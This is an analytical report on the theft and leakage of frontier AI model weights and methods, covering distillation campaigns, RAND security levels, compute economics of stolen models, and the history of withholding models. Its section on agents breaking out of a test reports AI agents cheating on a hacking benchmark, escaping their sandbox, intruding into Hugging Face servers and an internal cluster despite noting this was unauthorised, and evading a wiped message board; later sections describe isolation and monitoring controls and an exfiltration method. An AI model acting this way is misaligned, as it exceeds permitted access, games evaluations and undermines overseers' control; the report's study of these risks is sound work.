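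Compartments slow research because they stop people from learning from one another's failures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the conflict between security and productivity is probably worse for methods than for weights. A company can keep its weights on a few machines, but to protect its methods it has to restrict conversations, documents and travel. It might therefore reasonably choose high security for its weights and lower security for its methods. The second premise of the single-leak argument is that the power to self-improve lies in something people can copy. That premise then has two parts, one about weights and one about methods, which may fail at different times.

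An AI system's discoveries can leak too. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other officials called the risk neither immediate nor widespread. A mathematical discovery may fit into a few pages, so a spy who wanted only that discovery would not need to steal the model that made it.

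### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies use it legitimately to turn a large model into a smaller, cheaper one. A rival can also do it without permission by sending a model huge numbers of requests and training on the replies.

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed campaigns that had used about 24,000 accounts to hold some 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to stop. RAND's measures for SL3, the middle level of its security scale, include a limit on how many requests one set of credentials can make. Such a limit does little against someone with thousands of accounts unless the developer can tell that the accounts are linked.

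OpenAI had earlier accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using OpenAI's models in this way to develop its own, including the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek had not commented, according to The Decoder. By September 2026, US agencies had issued an advisory about the problem.

Sixteen million exchanges are still a small amount of training material. At 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens, while developers train large models on trillions. Distillation therefore works best for a company that already has a good model and wants to teach it particular skills. It would be a poor way to copy an automated researcher unless the rival could also record how the model behaves over long sessions, including its failed experiments. An outsider also cannot collect answers from a model that the developer uses only internally.

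Unauthorised use requires no training. Press reports in 2026 described people gaining access to models that their developers had restricted to selected users. An intruder of this kind can use the full model on the developer's hardware, and so doesn't have the thief's usual problem of finding enough chips. But the developer can see the requests and cut off the account. To run a self-improvement loop this way, an intruder would have to use a noticeable share of the company's compute for months without being questioned. A few hours of access would be enough, however, to find a software flaw or copy out a valuable result, and closing the account would not undo that.

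### What has leaked so far

The best-known leak of model weights involved Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the model to researchers who applied for access, and within two weeks anybody could download it. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. RAND counts one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

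Both models had already left their developers' own systems when they leaked, so these cases are better evidence about the risk of sharing weights with selected partners than about the risk of theft. The leaks were decisive only for the withholding strategy. Meta could not make LLaMA private again, and a few months later it published the weights of the next version itself. Neither model could do AI research, so we can't infer from these cases what would happen if a model with that ability leaked.

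Large technology companies have lost other secrets to intruders. RAND notes that hackers stole trade secrets from Google and other leading US companies in Operation Aurora, and that the Lapsus$ group took source code from Microsoft in 2022. Several US intelligence agencies have also suffered severe breaches.

No comparable theft of a leading company's newest weights is publicly known. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, the *Financial Times*'s December 2026 report on security at OpenAI and Anthropic contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

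The absence of a publicly known theft is weak reassurance, because the public record would probably look much the same if one had taken place. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the state operations they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A state that had stolen a model would also want to hide the theft, partly so it could steal the next one.

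### Five levels of attacker

RAND's scale for protecting weights runs from SL1 to SL5. Each level describes which attackers a system can probably stop, and RAND suggests the minimum protection needed to reach it. RAND based the levels and the suggested protections on written evidence and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
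|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few copies of the weights, interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
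| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everybody, eight independent layers |

Each layer of security gives the developer another chance to stop an attack. If an attacker has a one-in-five chance of getting through any single layer, two layers let through 4% of attacks and eight let through fewer than one in 300,000. But these figures hold only if the layers are independent. An employee with permission to use the weights may already be past several layers, and a forgotten copy on a less secure machine may be protected by none of them. RAND stresses that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another.

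SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. Protection against them starts at SL3, so a company slightly below SL3 may still be vulnerable to one of its own employees. The experts disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen or fewer, while others thought that unnecessary or impossible.

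SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much priority the attacker gives the operation. SL4 is meant to stop the kind of operation that a leading state can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 is meant to stop the handful that matter most to it. A model on the verge of driving its own improvement would presumably be among any intelligence service's top priorities, so SL5 is the relevant standard for the argument about a single leak. Even if each operation had only a 1% chance of success, ten a year against the same developer would create a nearly 10% annual chance of at least one theft.

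RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the other levels. It says that a system at SL4 can "likely thwart" most of the attacks in its class, but only that one could plausibly claim the same of a system at SL5. Some of its experts believed that SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The second view has some historical support, since SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence, and intelligence agencies have lost secrets.

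### At or slightly below SL3

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at both companies, agrees with it. She said that they are "not even fully" at SL3, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

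Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required. Responding to the *Financial Times*, Anthropic called the protection of the most powerful models a matter of national security and said it needed more investment to counter states. According to Protothema, OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company offered a different rating in its reply.

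A company's single security rating can hide differences in how well its models are protected. According to Mathur, Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models on highly restricted computing clusters. Those models may be better protected than the rest. Still, the reported level is at least one step below the SL4 that Anthropic recommends for models able to automate research, and two below the level meant to stop a determined major power.

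Anne Neuberger, who has run the National Security Agency's intelligence operations and served as a deputy national security adviser in the White House, said that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Congressman Ro Khanna has also written letters about weight theft. Rosen wants the government to give companies access to classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. This would help because a company cannot easily plan against attacks it has never heard of. RAND also expects SL5 to require help from the national security community.

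### The price of SL5

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, since no developer could then protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers. It judged that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and put in place, which points to roughly 2029. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so a model worth stealing could exist before developers can protect it from such attackers.

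Part of the delay comes from needing hardware that did not exist at the time of RAND's study. Companies would need devices that hold the weights and answer requests without ever releasing the weights, much as a bank's security module signs a transaction without revealing its secret key. Nearly all of RAND's experts also favoured confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, but in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for use at scale.

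SL5 would considerably change daily work. It requires weights that are not serving customers to stay on a network with no outside connection, and strict rules prevent even authorised staff from taking out large amounts of data. If the system breaks down, engineers may not plug in an outside device to find the fault. The company must also routinely inspect equipment, restrict its software and hardware suppliers, and protect executives and other staff who handle sensitive material. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the security gain would justify the burden for a company acting alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

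Anthropic's decisions in November 2026 give a rough idea of what a smaller improvement requires. The company postponed its next training run by at least six weeks to strengthen the protection of its weights and the reliability of its models' behaviour. Mathur reports that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It was also replacing outside software with its own versions and preparing to move more research into secure environments to protect its methods. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that smaller research projects continued, and that Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

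Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This shows how much AI can help a defender, so RAND's estimate of five years may be too pessimistic. But the number of repairs does not show how many flaws remain, or how many of the repaired ones could have let an intruder reach the weights.

Whether better security is worth a six-week delay depends on the competitor. Mathur puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If the gap is nine months and a theft would eliminate it, the delay preserves more expected lead than it loses once it reduces the chance of theft by more than about 15 percentage points. Against an American rival that is three months behind and does not intend to steal anything, the same delay loses nearly half the lead and gains nothing. A company competing mainly with other American developers will therefore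 tend to adopt less security than its country would want. This is the best argument for Neuberger's view that governments should require it, since a rule that delayed every American developer equally would not change their order.

### Agents that broke out of a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, with no human thief involved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were searching outside systems for answers to the test. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model.

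The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board, 93% were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they kept breaking into systems because they wrongly believed that the scoring would also check how they had obtained it. Some noted in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorised, but continued.

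*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and a limited amount of other private data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test material into a public dataset. Agents also gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI.

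OpenAI's customer data, products and services were unaffected, and the company did not list any model weights among the things the agents copied. Although the agents' actions reached the outside world, the model ran on OpenAI's machines throughout. OpenAI was therefore able to stop the tests and quarantine the weights, which no developer can do with a stolen copy. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred its researchers from using it.

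The incident is still relevant to the theft of weights. These agents were looking for test answers, but a model trying to copy itself elsewhere, or working for someone who wanted it copied, would need similar skills. Control of a research cluster does not necessarily give access to weights, and the weights of the most valuable models may have had further protection. But the agents got that far without human guidance, so a developer now has to defend its weights against the model itself as well as against outsiders and staff. RAND's 2024 scale ranks human attackers and has no separate category for a capable model already inside the developer's systems.

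The delay before anyone understood what was happening is just as worrying. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and the alert that exposed the whole operation came 54 days later, on 19 July. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. One internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests, but the agents had a new board within days.

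Even in the eight days between the first intrusion into Hugging Face's servers and the alert, a thief could have sent a two-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection more than 40 times. This assumes that the thief had access to the weights and faced no limit on outgoing data, neither of which the incident established. It illustrates why RAND wants physical limits on outgoing data as well as monitoring, because if copying the weights takes months, a developer can take weeks to notice an intruder and still prevent the theft.

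### Training without the internet

After July, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems with several barriers around each model. A sandbox restricts what the model can do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and an outer boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes monitoring of every internal use in which a model has tools. The company concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

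The new arrangement failed within two months. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration mistake and reached a chatbot run by another company. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for the rest of the month. It had kept connections to a few services, such as logging and authentication. When it had its own AI agents attack the system, they found flaws in almost every one of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Each flaw allowed limited internet access.

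In October OpenAI resumed training with no live internet access. Its models now practise on a large indexed collection of stored web pages and in simulated online environments. InfoCom reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced the change. Both companies were able to continue training, which is evidence against the view that isolation is impractical. But isolating models from the internet is easier than isolating the weights from everyone who works on them. An unnamed OpenAI security engineer pointed out in September that thousands of researchers build, alter and test the training environments, and each of them needs some form of access.

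OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In that time, a one-gigabit-per-second connection could carry about 0.2% of a two-terabyte model, so a halt that quick would prevent the theft of the full weights. It might not protect a training method, which could be sent out in the first second. The 35 seconds also start only once somebody has noticed the problem and given the order.

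The barriers also weaken as a model moves into use. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. When employees, and later customers, use the model for practical work, it has much wider access to files and networks, and OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour. A model that does a company's research most needs isolation, but it is also one of the hardest to isolate because it needs access to code, experiments and colleagues' notes to be useful.

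## What the holder of a stolen model could do with it

After a model is stolen, its developer still has the original and usually far more hardware than the thief. What the thief can do with the copy, and how quickly, therefore depends mostly on what the thief has besides the weights.

### What the loop needs besides weights

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario written as a forecast, gives a rough idea of how a leading company might divide its compute. In June 2027, an imaginary American company called OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its research model and 25% for experiments. The rest goes to uses such as training, generating data and serving customers. If those proportions are about right, running the stolen model would be one of the smaller uses of compute.

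Training a successor is harder with little hardware. A run that takes the developer three months would take a thief with a tenth of the chips two and a half years. The thief could avoid most of that wait by training the stolen model further instead of starting from scratch, though this limits how much the design can change.

Training a successor also requires data, such as practice tasks whose answers a computer can check. The stolen model could write many of these tasks itself. It couldn't reconstruct the developer's records of failed experiments, so the thief would have to repeat some of the failures.

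Even running the model requires some knowledge of its design. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant guesses that someone with only a list of named arrays of numbers might need anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years to get a model working, depending on how unusual its design is. Running Google's Gemma model properly took engineers a fair amount of effort, even though they had a paper describing it and a faulty implementation. But the same participant expects that anyone able to steal the weights could also steal much of the code, so the difficulty of running the model would only delay them.

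Stealing a model's weights does not necessarily give the thief the methods for building the next model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal the architecture and little else about how the developer does research. But if the developer trained the model on internal documents, the thief could ask it about the company's methods. Companies are probably most likely to train a model this way when they build it to do their own research.

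Finally, the thief needs good procedures for testing ideas and building them into the next model, which Burtsev's operational closure measures.

### How many researchers a thief could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce by dividing the text a company's hardware can generate by the text one researcher's work requires. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's workday. The result is

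10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, still assuming today's running costs.

Scaling this down for a thief requires knowing how much hardware OpenAI uses. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.74 million of these at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its compute that year for inference. If a thief also keeps half for experiments and training, each H100-equivalent supports about 11.5 researchers. The table applies that ratio to three hypothetical thieves.

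| Holder | H100-equivalents | Researchers, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 100 | 1,100 | 110 to 11,000 |
| Medium-sized AI company | 50,000 | 570,000 | 57,000 to 5.7 million |
| State project with a quarter of China's compute | 1.15 million | 13 million | 1.3 to 130 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 20 million | 2 to 200 million |

The figure for China, 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, is an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported in ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). It includes smuggled chips and about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese users rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) excludes both and gives a much lower figure of roughly a million H100-equivalents owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025, just over 5% of the world's AI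 compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025.

Most of the criminal group's thousand AI researchers would have little to do, because the group would have only 50 chips left for experiments. That is far too few to test whether an idea works in a large model. Large companies would face a similar shortage. If OpenAI had 3,000 human researchers at the end of 2025, the half of its chips used for research would have given each of them nearly 300. Split among 20 million AI researchers, the same chips would provide about one for every 23 researchers.

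A thief could rent more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one. That is at most $50,000 a year per H100-equivalent. At that price, a hundred chips would cost up to $5 million a year and 50,000 up to $2.5 billion. An order for a hundred chips could easily pass as ordinary business, but a very large one would be hard to hide, particularly since five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. Those companies could check their largest customers if governments required it, and two Washington think tanks have called for tighter rules on renting to China.

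### A thief with a tenth of the compute

Ord writes the growth equation for fully automated research with the hardware shown separately:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

C is the compute that runs the AI researchers, δ (delta) measures how productive each researcher is, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Ord does not apply the equation to theft, so the calculation below is this report's own illustration, not a published estimate.

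Suppose a thief copies the model and all the methods behind it, so that both sides start with the same A, but has only a tenth of the compute. C^λ is then smaller by a factor of 10^λ, and everything else in the equation is the same. The thief therefore goes through the same levels of software as the developer did, but takes 10^λ times as long to get from one level to the next.

| Thief's share of the developer's compute | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.4 |
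|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.5 times slower | 2 times | 2.6 times |
| One fifth | 2.6 times | 5 times | 9.5 times |
| One tenth | 4 times | 10 times | 25 times |
| One thousandth | 63 times | 1,000 times | 16,000 times |

If λ is 1, a thief with a tenth of the developer's compute would need a year to reach the level that the developer reached five weeks after the theft. The thief would fall behind by almost 11 more months every year.

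β has disappeared from the comparison, because ideas get harder to find at the same rate for both sides. The slowdown is therefore the same whether research is accelerating or fading, and the uncertainty about r, which matters so much for the developer's own progress, has no effect on it. The uncertainty about λ matters a great deal, however. Since Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.40 may well be too high, the first two columns are more plausible than the last.

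The need to run experiments does not change the thief's slowdown much if compute and labour can partly replace each other. If the elasticity of substitution between them is exactly 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume, a thief with a tenth of the developer's labour and a tenth of its experiments still has a tenth of its combined research effort. But if progress requires some experiments that are too large for the thief's compute, the thief gets stuck instead of slowing down.

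### What the calculation leaves out

The equation covers only research done by AI systems, so it leaves out the thief's human staff. In Chan and colleagues' example, the developer's first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months with λ at 1.4. A thief with a tenth of the compute would need more than nine years for the same doubling. A country with thousands of its own AI researchers would progress faster than that even without a stolen model.

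Recent history also suggests that a hardware shortage matters less than the equation implies. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to ServerNews. Even with λ at 0.6, a sixteenth of the compute would make progress about five times slower and add nearly ten months to the gap every year. The institute considers distillation, which lets Chinese developers learn from other developers' models, one of the main reasons the gap is so small.

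This comparison may overstate what a thief could do, though. People still did much of the research in 2026, and China has plenty of skilled people. If AI systems take over the research, the number of researchers a country has will depend mainly on its chips, and the equation should become more accurate.

The ratio of the thief's compute to the developer's would also change after the theft. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If the developer's compute keeps quadrupling each year, a thief who starts with a tenth as much and adds nothing will have a fortieth as much a year later, while one who triples their hardware will have about a thirteenth. But a model that is good at breaking into computers might help its holder steal compute, and a state could take over its own companies' data centres.

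Further thefts would help a slow thief more than extra hardware would. A thief who copied the newest model every six months would stay within about six months of the developer, however few chips the thief had, because the developer would in effect be doing the research for both of them. The developer therefore has a strong reason to improve security even after a theft.

The developer might also pause its work. Suppose it stops for four months right after the theft, while a thief who is four times slower keeps working. The thief makes as much progress as the developer would have made in one month, and takes the lead. Once the developer resumes, it catches up in about 40 days. A short pause would therefore not give a lasting lead to a thief with much less compute, although the thief would have the most capable system in the world for several months. Against a thief with equal compute, the developer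 would never make up the four months by research alone.

### When the theft happens

Stolen weights do not improve by themselves, so they lose value as newer models appear. How fast they lose value depends on where the model stands relative to the threshold.

Before the threshold, a stolen model is a tool for the thief's own researchers. Banerjee thinks the main reason to steal an unreleased model is to speed up research. In Banerjee's example, the model makes research five times as fast, and a lagging country that stole it could get the same speedup. The thief would gain much less if its own models were nearly as good. If the best Chinese company is six and a half months behind and keeps pace, it will match today's best American model in that time anyway, so a copy saves it at most six and a half months. The research it does with the copy in the meantime could have a lasting effect, though.

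A model stolen at the threshold can do most of the work of improving itself, if the thief's research system is good enough to keep the improvement going. The developer's software advantage disappears, and compute becomes the main difference between the two sides.

A model stolen after the threshold is more capable but goes out of date faster. Suppose that, in Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, the thief needs two months to get the stolen model running. In that time, the developer's software improves by a factor of about 1.4 if the theft happens at the start of the acceleration, and by a factor of eight if it happens after six doublings, roughly 15 months in.

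Even so, a thief who can steal only once does better by waiting. Suppose the thief is ten times slower than the developer and makes no progress without the stolen model. If the theft happens at the start, then after a year the thief will be where the developer was at month 1.2. If the thief waits six months before stealing, the thief will end the year where the developer was at month 6.6. Slower thieves gain more by waiting, because nearly all their progress comes from the theft. Waiting is risky only if the developer's security might improve in the meantime. The temptation to steal the developer's models therefore grows throughout an acceleration.

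### The theft in *AI 2027*

The Chinese government has to make this choice in *AI 2027*. In mid-2026, its intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and strengthen its security. They could take Agent-1, which makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster, but they decide to wait for a better model and risk losing their chance.

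In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress. Using an insider's credentials, they copy about 4% of the model from each of some 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid an obvious spike in network traffic. The theft takes less than two hours. An AI system that monitors traffic detects the transfer, but too late to prevent it. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails. Its spies regularly obtain algorithmic secrets, but these are not very useful to a country without a major AI project.

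The stolen model is out of date almost at once. In March, OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of Agent-2 to make the discoveries behind Agent-3. By August, the Chinese company DeepCent has tested Agent-2, put it to work and trained it further, but DeepCent is progressing half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has less compute. By then, China has 10% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has 20%. In the equation above, half the compute means half the speed if λ is 1, so the scenario's result is close to the middle column of the table.

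DeepCent is then two months behind OpenBrain. Its AI systems make algorithmic progress ten times as fast as people could alone, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 in June to 25 in August, so its two-month lead is equivalent to between 20 months and four years of algorithmic progress by people working alone.

The theft also changes how the governments behave. It brings China close enough to frighten the American government, though China is still behind. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, which makes most of the chips for American AI. By August, the hawks in the Chinese leadership want action against Taiwan. China would like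 an arms control treaty, but its approaches to the United States produce no agreement.

The scenario illustrates how a theft might go, and its outcome follows from its assumptions. It describes its forecasts for 2027 as much less certain than those for 2025 and 2026, and says that progress could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. The most useful part is the reasoning about compute, because it explains how a thief could benefit greatly and still fall behind.

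A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, includes the same theft in a more crowded race. OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of two American competitors when DeepCent, more than six months behind, steals Agent-2. In such a race, a theft can matter enormously to the thief but change little for the leader, which already has two rivals close behind.

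### When improvements pass between laboratories

The discussion so far assumes that the thief and the developer improve their models separately. Burtsev also considers what happens when laboratories learn from one another, through published research, shared software, staff who change jobs or access to the same models. He finds that the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single laboratory is.

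Each laboratory has a reproduction number for the improvements it makes itself. Burtsev adds a number for every pair of laboratories, which measures how strongly an improvement at one raises research at the other, compared with how fast new problems get harder there. He arranges all of these in a matrix K and defines

R_net = ρ(K).

Here ρ (rho) is the spectral radius of the matrix, the factor by which a small improvement eventually grows or shrinks with each trip around the whole network. Without delays, the field is self-amplifying when R_net is above 1.

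Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and an improvement at either one also leads to 0.3 of an improvement at the other. One improvement then produces 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 improvements in the first round and 1.21 in the second, and the total keeps growing. Alone, each laboratory's improvements would fade. With six laboratories, lower numbers could sustain growth. If each has a reproduction number of 0.5 and passes on 0.12 to each of the other five, R_net is again 1.1.

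Theft usually moves improvements in only one direction. Suppose the second laboratory steals from the first and gives nothing back. One improvement at the first laboratory then produces 1.1 improvements in the first round, 1.12 in the second, 1.09 in the third and about 0.5 in the tenth. The thief benefits, but R_net is still 0.8, so the field as a whole does not become self-amplifying. For that, improvements have to flow back to the first laboratory, for example because the thief publishes its results, sells its models or is spied on itself.

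A single theft raises the thief's starting level once, while the numbers in Burtsev's matrix describe what happens to each new improvement. Repeated thefts, distillation and staff moves between companies fit the matrix better because they are ongoing.

The result suggests that one company's tests may not be enough to judge how dangerous a leak would be. Every company could correctly report that its own research falls short of the threshold even though the industry as a whole has passed it. A leak from a company below the threshold could then matter more than its own measurements suggest, if it opens a lasting exchange of improvements with others. Nobody has measured how strongly improvements pass between real laboratories, so Burtsev's result shows only that this is possible.

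### Would one theft be decisive?

A theft is decisive for the withholding strategy only if the copy spreads. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish a stolen American model, because exposure would do it serious diplomatic harm. The state might sell copies to other states, perhaps for more than $100 million, though open models only a few months behind would reduce the price. Activists who believe that all models should be open might release a stolen model for free, which would leave the developer with nothing to withhold.

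One theft probably wouldn't decide the competition unless the thief had nearly as much compute as the developer. The theft eliminates the developer's software lead at first, but a thief with a tenth of the compute then starts to fall behind again. Few organisations have enough hardware to stay close. According to Epoch AI, the fifth-largest American developer, SpaceXAI, had about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a third of OpenAI's total. With λ between 0.6 and 1, a thief of that size would improve its software at a third to half of OpenAI's speed. A state that put most of its national compute into one project could do better, and it could also steal again.

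The more serious competitive effect may be that the developer becomes less willing to slow down. If the developer works for six months after the theft and then stops, a thief who is four times slower needs another 18 months to catch up, which leaves substantial time for safety work. If the thief has half the developer's compute instead of a tenth, and λ is still 0.6, the developer gets only three months. A developer that doesn't know how much hardware the thief has can't tell how long it could safely stop, and may decide not to stop at all. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a rival with a decisive military lead could also prompt states to threaten or take preemptive action.

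A thief may be able to do serious harm without catching up with the developer. A thief on the developer's path reaches every level that the developer reaches, only later. If the developer's software becomes dangerous six months after the theft, a thief with a tenth of the compute gets there after two years with λ at 0.6 and after five years with λ at 1. By then the developer may be far ahead, but its lead protects people only if it has produced defences that work against the thief's weaker system. *AI 2027 Response*, a forum post, similarly argues that a few months' difference in ability between rival AI systems can be enormous, but that the weaker system might still be able to do catastrophic harm.

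A small group with 100 H100s would have about one 17,000th of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. With λ at 0.6, it would need almost a year to match a day of OpenAI's progress, so it could not run a meaningful improvement loop. It could still use the model as it was when stolen. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would fill 25 of them, and four servers with eight chips each would have enough memory to run it. Renting those servers at the price above would cost at most $1.6 million a year. The group would not need to improve the model if it could already help make a biological weapon or break into important computer systems.

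## Whether withholding a model can work

A developer that withholds a model only to gain time can succeed even if the model is eventually leaked or stolen, as long as the delay is long enough to be useful and its drawbacks aren't too great.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019 but delayed releasing the full model. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news, so at first it published only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

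By June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained a model the same size as GPT-2 in about a week, on at least as much hardware as OpenAI had used. He planned to publish it but changed his mind after talking to others, including OpenAI staff. He decided that GPT-2 might be fairly harmless, but that researchers needed a habit of respecting one another's caution before somebody built a dangerous model. Two months later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a replication, so OpenAI's secret lasted about six months.

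Leahy's copy was much weaker than the original GPT-2. Its perplexity on one standard test was 109, compared with 8.6 for the original. OpenAI had not published every detail of the training, and Leahy had made mistakes. He thought the problems were easy to fix, and that even his flawed weights could save someone a lot of computing in building a better model. Someone who stole OpenAI's own weights would have had GPT-2's full ability immediately.

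GPT-2 was probably not dangerous enough to test whether withholding works. Little happened after the full release, and little would probably have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

### EleutherAI's case for release

A year later Leahy took the opposite position and co-founded EleutherAI, which set out in July 2020 to build a public equivalent of GPT-3.

EleutherAI argued that the GPT-3 paper had done nearly all the damage by showing how simple the method was. Anyone with enough money could build a similar model by making an existing design bigger, and OpenAI had estimated its lead at about six months at best. EleutherAI also assumed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the harm. If those actors are rich enough to train their own models, withholding mostly stops people who want to study the dangers. Some of that research requires the weights,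 because researchers have to look inside the model. Some abilities worth studying also appear only in large models.

EleutherAI was confident that another model the size of GPT-3 would not cause a catastrophe, because GPT-3 already existed and had not caused one. It would not have released a model with a quadrillion weights, about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might do. This is a good argument for publishing an equivalent of something that others already have, but it does not support publishing the first model of a new and more dangerous kind, which is what a leak of a self-improving system would amount to.

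Later events supported the claim that rivals would catch up, but most rivals took longer than six months. Two of the rival models that EleutherAI listed, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, were older than GPT-3 and no more than a tenth of its size. Chinese and South Korean companies announced models of about GPT-3's size roughly a year after the GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI's own largest model had 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, though Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe it as the largest public English language model of its time. The public could not freely download a model of GPT-3's size until BLOOM appeared in July 2022, more than two years after the GPT-3 paper. Knowing that something is possible helps a lot, but people without much money may still need years to do the remaining work.

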